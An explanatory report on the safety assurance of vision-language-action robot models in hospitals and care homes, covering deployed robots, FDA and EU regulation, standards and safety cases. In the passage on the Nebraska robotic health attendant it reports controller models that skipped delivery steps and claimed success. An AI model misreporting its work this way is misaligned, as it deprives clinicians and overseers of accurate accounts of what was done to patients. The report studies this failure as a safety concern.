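# Safety assurance of general-purpose robot foundation models in healthcare, and the conditions for trusting them

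## Robot foundation models and where hospitals and care homes use robots now

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many tasks, and often from many kinds of robot, so that developers can adapt it to new tasks. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Companies and research groups want to bring these models into hospitals and care homes, where many patients are frail and staff cannot always put an error right afterwards. Safety assurance means gathering and arranging evidence that a machine is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers have long done this for machines whose behaviour they specified themselves, but a VLA model learns its behaviour from data, which causes much of the difficulty in assuring its safety.

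Hospitals have mostly not used robot foundation models so far. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in the field, including models that have folded laundry, made espresso and cleaned homes that were not in their training data. Robots carry medicines and linen through dozens of hospitals every day, but none of the companies whose hospital robots are described below has clearly said that a VLA model controls them.

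### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a nurse tells a robot to give a patient a cup of water. A VLA model receives the instruction, one or more camera images, and the robot's state, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. Neural networks called encoders turn each input into lists of numbers. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into small patches and computes one list for each patch. A large network then combines the numbers from the images, the instruction and the robot's state. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the encoding stage "perception" and the large network the "brain".

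Developers usually build that large network from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web to connect words with what a picture shows. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The web data can help the model handle a cup shaped unlike any in those recordings. When the developers of one VLA model, π0.5, left out parts of the training data to see what each part contributed, the web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects. Kadam and Parsa report that its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

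The network's output is a short run of future movements, which roboticists call an action chunk. In symbols, the model is a conditional probability:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid I, \ell, q)$$

The model $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible chunks. The chunk, to the left of the bar, holds $H$ actions, each something like "move the gripper this far in this direction and keep it closed". The terms to the right of the bar are everything the model receives at one moment, which is the images $I$, the instruction $\ell$ and the robot's state $q$.

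A conventional controller, the same sort of software that runs a factory arm, then drives the motors through the actions in the chunk. Chunks are needed partly because the network computes only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. At two computations and fifty commands a second, for instance, each chunk must hold at least 25 actions. When the chunk runs out, or somewhat earlier, the cameras supply new images and the cycle starts again.

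In that example, the arm can follow commands based on an old image for half a second, which is long enough for a patient to turn her head. Most VLA models also use only current inputs, so unless the developers add a memory, the network has no record of whether the patient has already had her drink.

The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* reserves the term VLA for systems that require both images and language as input and generate control commands directly from them. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only picks the next item from a menu of prewritten skills.

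### Why the same words can produce different movements

There is usually more than one good way to reach for a cup, and the training recordings will contain several. Many current models handle this by sampling, with methods called diffusion and flow matching. They start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth chunk of actions. A different random start can send the arm round the other side of the cup.

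Some VLA models skip the random draw and compute a single chunk, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. But inputs on a ward are never identical. The blind may be half down, the cup may stand two centimetres further left, or the nurse may say "beaker" instead of "cup", and the output shifts by an amount nobody can predict. The shift may be harmless, but Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

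A programmed robot is easier to inspect than one controlled by a VLA model. Hobbit, a research robot for older people living at home, runs on a state machine, which is a list of the conditions the robot can be in and the rules for moving between them. An engineer can read a rule, ask what happens if the sensor is wrong, and check that every path ends in an acceptable state. Most recent VLA models have between three and seven billion parameters, which are numbers set during training, and no parameter corresponds to a rule such as "stop if someone is in the way". Some models print a subtask in words before they move, such as "pick up the cup". This helps an observer follow the plan, but it does not explain why the gripper closes where it does.

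Many programmed robots are only partly transparent because they rely on learned networks to find objects in an image, and those networks make mistakes that no rule predicts. Programmed robots are also rigid. When a ward wants its robot to do something slightly different, a developer has to change the code. This rigidity is the main practical argument for learned models, and it is a strong argument in a building where every room and every patient differs.

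### What hospitals hope to gain

The argument for robots in healthcare starts with a shortage of staff. The World Health Organization estimated that the world lacked about 5.8 million nurses in 2023. In a survey of more than 43,000 US healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, 56 per cent of nurses reported burnout and 41 per cent intended to leave their jobs. *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* (Kim, Windle and colleagues, 2026) cites both the shortage and the survey findings as reasons for building a robot that can take over some of a nurse's work.

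Much of that work is walking. In October 2026, the trade news site PYMNTS described a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to carry specimens to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day, which took at least 90 minutes in total. The account comes from Arrive AI, which supplies specimen robots to her employer, but it is plausible. A larger claim appears in a release by Diligent Robotics (2026), the Texas maker of a delivery robot called Moxi. In it, an executive of Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits the robot with more than 40,000 deliveries and with saving over 16,000 hours of staff time. That is about 24 minutes per delivery, compared with six to nine minutes for each Indiana trip. Hospitals differ in size, and a long pharmacy run may well take 24 minutes, but the release gives no method for counting the hours.

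Even on the modest figure, a hospital without robots loses nursing time every day, and some patients wait for someone to answer their call bell or go without help at meals. The risks of a robot therefore have to be compared with those of the ward as it is, short of staff. That comparison does not automatically favour robots, because a hospital could spend the same money on staff, if it can find them. Serve Robotics (2026), which agreed in January 2026 to buy Diligent, expects each hospital to pay between $200,000 and $400,000 a year for Moxi.

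### In daily use: robots that carry things

Moxi is a wheeled robot with an arm. It collects lab samples, medicines and linen and delivers them around the building, calling the lift when needed. In February 2026, CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* reported that 25 US hospitals had a Moxi, a figure from Diligent. The article also drew on interviews with hospitals. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, with 900 beds, uses three of the robots, and a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York, uses eight. This fits Serve Robotics' figure of "nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities", about four per hospital.

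In July 2025 Diligent Robotics (2025) claimed deployments across more than 30 US health systems. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 25 hospitals seven months later, because a health system normally runs at least one hospital and often several. The missing figures matter more for safety. The August 2026 release gives the number of deliveries, but not how many failed, how many collisions occurred, or how often staff had to rescue the robot.

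Diligent has not said that a VLA model drives Moxi. In October 2025, Diligent Robotics (2025) wrote that it was "developing an end-to-end action model" for navigation and manipulation, which would be a network that turns sensor data directly into movement. When the company began to roll out Moxi 2.0 in August 2026, it instead described a "World Model" that learns from the fleet's experience. In robotics, that term usually means a network that predicts what will happen next. The company does not say whether this model also chooses the robot's movements or whether it takes instructions in words. Moxi may therefore already run on some kind of robot foundation model, but outsiders cannot tell.

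The German company NEURA Robotics launched a healthcare unit on 30 September 2026 with a robot that moves hospital beds. The beds are empty, which removes most of the risk to patients. According to PYMNTS, NEURA leases the robot for a monthly fee and projects that each one will free more than 1,300 staff hours a year for patient care, somewhat less than one full-time job. Two weeks later NEURA Robotics (2026) announced Neuron AI, its own foundation model, which combines 3D vision, touch, sound and language and runs on five of the company's robot types. By that description it closely resembles a VLA model. It is unclear whether Neuron AI controls the bed robot.

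Learned models are further from use in care homes. Lio, a robot that works in care facilities, follows scripts to make deliveries, give reminders, guide exercises and hand over objects. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids making beds and bringing residents water for their pills in 2036. They write that most robots deployed today are still single-purpose machines and that the more versatile ones "remain glitchy".

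### Announced, or under study

PeritasAI, which sells software for coordinating the work around operations, has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 it and its partner Lightwheel (2026) announced a programme, at an estimated $56 million, under which up to 200 humanoid robots would "begin deployment over 2026 and 2027" in areas such as sterile processing, operating-room support and logistics. The companies said that first pilots were under way with hospitals, but did not name the hospitals or say what model would control the robots. The announcement is not evidence that any humanoid has yet worked in an operating department.

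Two German university hospitals are studying robots on their wards. LMU's *Helga the Robot in Trial Operation on the Children's Ward* (2026) describes a Munich study, under way since the spring, of whether a talking robot can help staff monitor children with mild concussion. University Hospital Würzburg is trying out a four-legged robot of a type normally used to inspect oil platforms and wind farms. The Würzburg project has 1.78 million euros from a federal programme for natural-language robots in healthcare. Neither hospital describes its robot as running on a VLA model.

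Researchers have brought VLA models closest to medical treatment in surgery, but only in tests outside patients. *SurgVLA-Bench*, from June 2026, proposes a benchmark for such models in keyhole surgery. *Surgical WAM* (2026) ran π0.5 on four surgical benchmark tasks, where the model succeeded in 22.3 per cent of attempts on average. *SurgVIL* (2026) tested learned surgical controllers, not necessarily VLA models, on artificial tissue, pig organs and chicken breast. Researchers are cautious because trying a new controller on a physical robot is slow, expensive and potentially unsafe when live anatomy is involved, according to *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026).

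### A robotic health attendant in an empty room

Kim and colleagues tested a multifunctional robot in an unoccupied patient room at Nebraska Medicine in Omaha and reported what went wrong. The robot, a TIAGo Pro with two arms on a wheeled base, had five jobs: delivering an object, recording a consultation, observing a patient, answering a patient's questions from approved leaflets, and giving medication reminders. No patients or clinical staff took part.

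A vision-language model, rather than a VLA model, directs this robot. It reads the request and a description of the task in ordinary language, then calls tools one after another from a set of 28. Each tool is a conventional program that does one thing, such as driving to a stored position or closing the gripper. To pick up a bottle, the system measures where the bottle is, and a motion planner computes a path for the arm, which the software checks before the arm moves. The team chose this design because it regards a learned end-to-end controller as a "black box" that clinicians cannot inspect or adjust. It would use a VLA model only for confined steps, such as the last adjustment before a grasp, with explicit checks around it. The team acknowledges that scripted motion limits the range of objects and situations the robot can handle.

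Delivery was the demanding job, with six phases and nineteen tool calls. The team ran ten trials, each a complete attempt at the task, with each of three models as the controller. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B, completed all ten. GPT-5.4-mini completed nine, but in the tenth it skipped the approach to the delivery table, opened the gripper too early and reported a successful delivery. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B completed six. In the other four it stopped partway through and also reported success.

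The immediate cause was the surrounding software. It treated any reply without a tool call as the end of the job and never compared the steps taken with the steps required, so a premature "delivered" ended the job. A designer can fix that by adding a separate completion check. The experiment cannot show why the models dropped the steps, but it does show that readable, checkable arm movements do not make the whole robot predictable when a learned model chooses their order.

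The robot completed the other four jobs in every trial with every model, but completion meant only that it had run its tools in sequence. In the patient-education job, it read its answer aloud without checking that anyone was in the room. The object-finding network often missed the medicine bottle until the researchers specified in the command that the bottle was white.

### Three tasks, and what can go wrong in them

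Most of the questions about safety look different depending on how close the robot comes to a patient's body. Three tasks mark out the range:

- **Task A:** the robot carries supplies along a corridor, from a store room to a nurses' station.
- **Task B:** the robot hands a drink to a patient in bed.
- **Task C:** the robot turns a patient in bed from back to side, as nurses regularly do for people who cannot move themselves, to prevent pressure sores.

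Commercial robots already do task A routinely. The chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai set the limit just beyond it when he told CBS News that "Robots touch things and people touch people." Task B exceeds that limit because the robot must hand the cup to someone who may be weak, confused or half asleep. In the Nebraska study the robot put the bottle on a table, which is easier than handing it to someone. For task C, engineers have built specialised lifting robots, such as RIBA in Japan, that move patients between bed and chair, but none of the robots described above turns a patient under the control of a VLA model.

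A *failure* occurs when the robot does not do the task as specified, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Harm* is injury or damage to a person's health. In care work, failure is a poor measure of harm, though people often use it as one. A robot that leaves a box of gloves at the wrong station in task A has failed, but it has only inconvenienced a porter. In task B, the robot might hand a glass of water, exactly as instructed, to a patient who has trouble swallowing after a stroke. The instruction was wrong for that patient, who may inhale the water, but the trial would still count as a success.

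A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, whether or not any harm occurs. In task A, one hazard is a heavy machine moving through a corridor where people walk with frames and crutches. In task B, the drink is a hazard for some patients, and so is a hard gripper near a face. Task C has the most hazards: the force of the robot's arms on thin skin and brittle bones, a catheter that can catch as the patient rolls, and the far edge of the mattress, which the patient could roll off.

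These distinctions affect how to interpret a figure such as 99 per cent. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be deadly in a hospital. These mistakes are individual movements, and many would not cause a trial to fail because the next chunk corrects them. Most of the rest would cause delays in task A, but a single one could break a hip in task C.

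A robot can also cause harm by failing to act. If it stops before touching the patient in task C, it has injured nobody, and a nurse who notices will turn the patient herself. But if the robot reports the turn as done, as the Nebraska models reported deliveries they had not made, the patient may lie on the same patch of skin for hours.

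## Intended use: what a general-purpose robot is approved to do

Regulators judge a machine for its intended use, which is what the maker says it is for, who will operate it, on which patients, and in what setting. Article 2 of the EU Medical Device Regulation bases intended use on the maker's statements on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for the maker's "objective intent" in much the same places.

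A robot's intended use determines whether it is a medical device. Section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers equipment intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The EU definition is similar but also includes compensating for a disability. Neither definition refers to the machine's intelligence or internal workings, so two identical robots can have different legal status if their makers describe them differently.

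### One robot, three legal positions

In task A, the robot carries supplies along a corridor, such as gloves from a store room to a nurses' station. This does not treat patients, so the robot comes under machinery and workplace safety law, as a motorised linen trolley would, and no medical regulator examines it before the hospital starts using it.

Turning a patient in bed to prevent pressure sores, which is task C, has a medical purpose. US device rules list a powered bed that turns patients who cannot get up, for purposes that include treating or preventing pressure sores. FDA places that bed in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and exempts it from review before sale. A two-armed robot would have the same purpose, but a device loses the exemption if it works by a fundamentally different technology, so the robot's maker would probably have to apply to FDA.

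Whether Task B, handing a drink to a patient in bed, makes the robot a medical device depends on how the maker markets it. If the maker sells it as a waiter for the ward, it has no medical purpose. If the maker claims that it helps people who cannot lift a cup because of a disability, it probably becomes a medical device in the EU. In the United States, it would then resemble the eating aids that the FDA lightly regulates as daily activity assist devices. In both cases, the robot makes the same movement and poses the same danger to a stroke patient who cannot swallow safely.

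The robot's regulatory status can change again if the drink is a medicine. A robot that carries a sealed medicine to a nurse is still only transporting it. If it hands the dose to the patient, its intended use includes giving the right drug, in the right amount, to the right person, at the right time. FDA has a class II category for home systems that release scheduled pills to a patient, which is a fairly close precedent. In the EU, powered devices that administer medicines are at least class IIa, so an independent assessor called a notified body must examine them. Lawyers could dispute whether handing over a cup counts as administering. Either way, mixing up two cups would be a medication error, even though the same mistake with water would be trivial.

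Intended use is therefore an imperfect guide to danger, because it depends more on the maker's claims than on the hazard. EU law partly corrects for this by requiring device makers to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, the maker of a supply robot that accepts spoken instructions can easily foresee that a hurried nurse will ask it to help turn a patient.

### The argument that a general-purpose robot cannot be shown safe

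The dependence on intended use leads to a simple argument against the whole enterprise:

1. A maker can show that a robot is safe only for a stated use.
2. A general-purpose robot has no single stated use.
3. So no maker can show that a general-purpose robot is safe.

There are good reasons to think that a robot's safety can be judged only for a stated use. The force that steadies a box can break a ninety-year-old's skin, so nobody can set a safe limit on force without knowing what the robot will touch. US law also ties safety to use. FDA judges a device's safety and effectiveness for the people and conditions of use given in its labelling. It also weighs the probable benefit against the probable risk, and it can't identify the benefit without a stated use.

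Some dangers, such as electric shock or a battery fire, are the same whatever the robot is doing, so engineers can test for them once. FDA guidance from 1998 on general and specific intended uses allows makers to describe some medical devices by a broad function, such as cutting tissue, without naming every operation. But a surgeon using a scalpel chooses and guides each cut, while a robot controlled by a VLA model takes over much of that work. A broad intended use that is acceptable for a scalpel is therefore much harder to justify for such a robot.

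The second premise is partly a matter of choice, since a maker can always write down a use, but keeping the robot within that use is difficult. According to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary of FDA's current thinking by the law firm Crowell & Moring, FDA recognises that open-ended inputs, variable outputs and later changes to a model can make a product's intended use harder to confine. A VLA model has all of these features. Even if the robot is labelled "supplies only", its network will produce some movement in response to almost any sentence.

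The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. A robot with no *single* stated use may still have twelve stated uses, with evidence for each. It follows only that nobody can show a robot to be safe for everything it might be told to do. That leaves three options: authorise the robot one task at a time, restrict it to a list of tasks, or examine its general competence, as medicine does with clinicians.

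### Authorising one task at a time

Drug regulators already approve each drug for particular conditions, and its maker must submit new evidence to add another. A robot could similarly be approved for task A at first, for task B after suitable trials, and perhaps never for task C.

Approving each task separately fits existing law and needs no theory of general competence. But each task then needs its own evidence, which removes some of the economic attraction of a machine that can learn new jobs cheaply. All the tasks also share one set of parameters, so retraining the network to add a thirteenth task may change its behaviour on the first twelve, a problem that drugs do not have. Approval for a task must therefore apply to a particular version of the model, and after each update the maker must either retest the old tasks or show that the model's behaviour on them has not changed.

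### Restricting the robot to a list

Here the maker replaces open conversation with a menu, or adds software that rejects any request not on the list before it passes from the nurse to the model. The Nebraska attendant, with its five fixed jobs, came close to this.

A list of permitted instructions does not limit how the robot moves when it carries them out. "Give Mr Khan his water" may be on the list, but the model still determines how near the gripper comes to his face. A request in ordinary language can also combine permitted and forbidden tasks. If Mr Khan has slid down the bed, a nurse may say "sit him up and give him his water", and some component has to detect that sitting him up is forbidden. If that component is another language model, it will sometimes make mistakes.

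A physical restriction is firmer, because a robot with no arms cannot turn a patient, whatever it is told. For task A, that may be the cheapest safety measure. It helps less with task B, because the robot needs an arm to hold out a cup, and that arm can also strike someone.

### Examining competence, as with clinicians

A nurse passes examinations, works under supervision and then practises within a defined scope, without being tested on every patient she will meet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, explores a similar route for devices built on generative AI models, which learn the patterns in their training data and produce new content of the same kind.

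The paper has no legal force. FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses. It contains 26 questions for the public, who had until 19 October 2026 to answer.

Traditional software testing runs a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. FDA is looking beyond its usual methods for generative devices because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to agency text quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The same reason applies directly to VLA models, since a robot's camera could encounter more scenes on a ward than anyone could stage for a test.

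FDA would assess competence in two stages. The first would be benchmarking, using standard tests away from patients. The second would be clinical confirmation, which could take any of five forms, from a review of old cases to a prospective trial. A device's risk would determine how much of each it needed.

### The two risk axes, and where the three tasks fall

FDA places each function of a device on a grid. The horizontal axis describes what the function does and how independently, and Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

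- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
- information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action under the supervision of a health professional;
- fully autonomous action.

The vertical axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act autonomously. Software that only provides information can also rank high, and one of the agency's examples is advice on adjusting insulin, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory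 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a function may also move up the grid when patients use it directly, because they may be less able to tell that an output is wrong.

FDA has not placed any robots on this grid. Applied to the three tasks, it gives roughly the following result.

| Task | What the robot does | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| A: carries supplies | Acts autonomously, but is probably not a medical device, so the grid would not apply | Mostly limited; severe if it knocks someone over |
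| B: hands over a drink | Acts under supervision if a nurse stays, autonomously if she leaves | Limited for most patients, severe for one who cannot swallow safely |
| B, with a medicine | The same | From limited to severe, depending on the drug and dose |
| C: turns a patient | Acts, presumably under supervision | Severe for a frail patient |

All the robots are at the "action" end of the horizontal axis because they move things, so they differ mainly on the vertical axis. For task B, the vertical position depends more on the patient than on the function. A maker would have to either assume the frailest patient, or exclude some patients from the intended use and rely on the ward to keep them away from the robot.

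"Supervised" also means something different for a robot than for software that proposes prescriptions. A doctor can read a prescription and refuse to sign it, but a nurse can't approve a VLA model's action chunks one by one, because each may last only half a second. She can only watch and intervene, which works if she notices the error and reaches the robot in time. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Lenz argues that greater autonomy raises the probability because there is less oversight. When a fast arm is near a face, a nurse in the room may lower that probability very little.

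Other gaps apply to any device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that FDA has not explained which functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would need, or how the grid relates to the existing classes I to III.

### Ten things to examine

FDA proposes ten elements for the benchmarking stage and would choose among them based on a device's intended use and risk. The first two columns below follow the list in Innolitics. The examples in the third column are for task B and do not come from FDA.

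| Element | What the tests would examine | Example in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to call for help; too many calls as well as too few | The patient coughs after the first sip |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative instructions, gradual drift, needless refusals | A visitor asks the robot to help the patient out of bed |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence | Two patients could be "Mrs Jones" |
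| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, special groups | The patient may have only thickened drinks |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions | A sign above the bed forbids food and drink |
| Quantities and measurement | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | The patient has a daily fluid limit |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust in the machine | The patient says no |
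| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, reworded or reordered inputs | The nurse says "beaker" instead of "cup" |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The patient speaks with a strong regional accent |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The gripper has not closed on the cup |

Much of the ten-element list applies surprisingly well to robots. The last element would have caught the false delivery reports in the Nebraska study. But the list was plainly drawn up with software in mind. None of its elements covers how hard a gripper presses, how fast an arm moves near a person, or what happens when a full cup slips, so a robot could do well on all ten and still bruise people. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* notes that FDA recognises that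 a generative function may be "integrated into a broader device", which leaves room for robots, but tests of the robot's body would have to come from elsewhere.

### The finished device and the model inside it

FDA would evaluate the final device as the user encounters it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch). This is a good rule for robots because the same VLA model may control a light arm with a soft gripper in one product and a heavy humanoid in another. The two robots may also differ in camera height and force limits, so a score obtained with one is weak evidence about the other.

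The maker of the robot may, however, know little about the model it has bought, so FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would send FDA confidential information, and companies that build devices on the model could refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the contents FDA has in mind include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and commitments to announce updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, a trade news site, compares the idea with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to FDA without revealing them to the drug company.

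A file of this kind would not authorise the model for any use. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A few hundred hospital robots are a small market for a company that sells a vision-language model to millions of office workers, and refusing a request for training records is quicker than fulfilling it.

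### Does the comparison with clinicians hold?

Examiners can judge from a few tests how a nurse will perform over a career, partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can turn one patient gently can usually turn another, and a person who has never seen a particular kind of bed will slow down and look. Nobody has established that the abilities of VLA models are correlated in the same way, and the failures after small changes of scene that Kadam and Parsa reviewed suggest that they are not.

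Industry has a different objection. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes testing for generalised "competency" and asks for tests of defined clinical tasks under the conditions of intended use. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on each axis. Without them, it argues, FDA may treat similar products differently, and makers may design products with the grid's boundaries in mind rather than the risk. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who have an interest in narrower duties, but on this point a cautious engineer would want the same thing.

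The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the competence approach gives up trying to test every input but keeps the stated use. Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, the ordinary checks that a product meets its specification and serves its users' needs. FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate a device for its "specific intended use", in a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Approval would therefore not cover everything a nurse might ask a robot to do.

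FDA received more than 500 public comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, and that FDA still plans to develop a policy. The head of the responsible FDA centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", both broad and on narrower topics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

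That may take a long time. According to Covington, FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came only years later. Lawyers also disagree about whether Congress would have to act. According to Mondaq's analysis, new legislation is almost certainly necessary, whereas Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit existing processes.

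### Has any regulator cleared a robot driven by a VLA model?

A spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that is generative.

The consultancy Innolitics counts one exception, an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, and Innolitics says the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens. This may explain the different counts, because FDA considers a device generative AI-enabled only if generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

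Of the models before the FDA, those most similar to VLA models read X-rays. In March 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a vision-language model that drafts findings for a radiologist. According to Mondaq, this status speeds up development and review but is not a clearance.

Whether FDA would treat a VLA model as generative AI is also unclear. FDA's definition refers to "derived synthetic content" such as images, audio and text. Many VLA models sample their movements using the same methods as image generators, but a movement is not content in the everyday sense, so a maker might argue that the discussion paper does not apply to its robot. The robot would still need clearance if its intended use were medical.

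### What EU law covers

The EU's binding rules also leave parts of a learned controller unexamined. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device with programmable electronics must offer "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". Repeatability is hard to show for a VLA model that draws a random number before each movement. A maker could fix the random number, or argue that the outcome is repeatable even if the path of the arm is not. The regulation has no specific test for either approach.

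The risk classes matter as much as the requirements. EU guidance puts powered hospital beds and patient hoists in class I, the lowest class, for which makers generally declare conformity themselves. The maker of a task C robot could argue that its product also belongs in class I. If that argument succeeded, no notified body would examine a robot that uses a neural network to turn frail people over.

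That classification would also affect how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies. AI in a medical device counts as "high-risk" only if device law already requires an outside assessment, so a class I turning robot would not qualify. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout its life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties address the learned controller more directly than device law does, although the Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy.

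The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and regulating them largely through device law.

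The AI Act also has a compulsory counterpart to FDA's voluntary master file. Providers of general-purpose AI models must give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open-source models. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines identify general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used in training and by their ability to generate language, images or video. A robot's VLA model, which outputs only movements, may therefore not qualify, even if the vision-language model it is built on does.

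The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, will be the main law for task A. It also matters for task C, because a medical device that is also machinery must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in device law. Under the regulation, a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not cause the machine to act beyond "its defined task and movement space", which comes close to requiring a list of tasks for a general-purpose robot.

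The same regulation requires an outside assessment of machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function, such as a network that detects people and stops the robot. If the VLA model only moves the arm and conventional software stops it, the requirement probably does not apply to the model. This makes some sense because the outside assessment covers the part that protects people, but it does not examine whether the model might choose the wrong cup. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model whose parameters no longer change after sale.

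### What the robot standards cover

Technical standards fill in much of the detail that laws omit. They are usually voluntary, but manufacturers normally follow them to show that a product complies with the law.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, which fetch and handle objects; physical assistants, such as devices that support a person's walking; and robots that carry people. A robot waiter in task B would be a mobile servant. The standard includes hazards from wrong autonomous decisions, which a maker can address by making the decisions more reliable or limiting their effects. It gives no method for measuring the reliability of a network that chooses its own movements. It also excludes medical devices, so the brochure's sentence about disability would put the same robot outside its scope. The revision, which ISO circulated as a draft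 titled *Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard beyond personal care.

Medical robots have their own standards within the IEC 60601 family on the safety of medical electrical equipment. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgery, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that physically interact with patients to rehabilitate, assess or compensate for impaired movement. Both date from 2019 and have since been amended. They thoroughly address electrical safety, unintended motion and the loss of essential functions, but neither was written for a robot that receives an open-ended instruction and plans its own movements.

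Task C fits neither standard well. It is not surgery, and IEC 80601-2-78 is aimed at exoskeletons and training robots, where the patient is strapped in and the movement is known beforehand, though a maker could argue that turning a paralysed patient compensates for lost movement. The maker would probably have to combine parts of that standard with parts of the standards for hospital beds and patient hoists, and justify whatever they don't cover through its own risk analysis.

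Humanoids also have to keep their balance. Most robot standards rely on an emergency stop that cuts the power, which leaves a wheeled machine standing still but makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto the patient. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that must actively keep their balance, on legs or wheels, but it covers only industrial use. A factory can train its workers and keep everyone else behind a line on the floor, but a ward cannot do the same with a confused patient who gets up at night.

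## The safety case: an argument that the robot is safe enough for one task

Where laws and standards leave a gap, the maker of a robot has to justify its safety independently. The maker usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard. A robot that works near patients always carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits.

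### What a safety case contains

Suppose a maker writes a small safety case for task A, carrying supplies along a corridor. The *claim* is that the robot will not run into anyone. The *evidence* is tests in which the fully loaded robot stopped within half a metre and its scanner detected people three metres away. The *argument* links the tests to the claim: a robot that detects people three metres away and stops within half a metre will stop in time. The *context* is the set of conditions the claim covers, such as this corridor, a top speed and a dry floor. An *assumption* is something the maker accepts without proof, for instance that nobody steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot. If a patient does, the robot will hit her even though the test results are correct.

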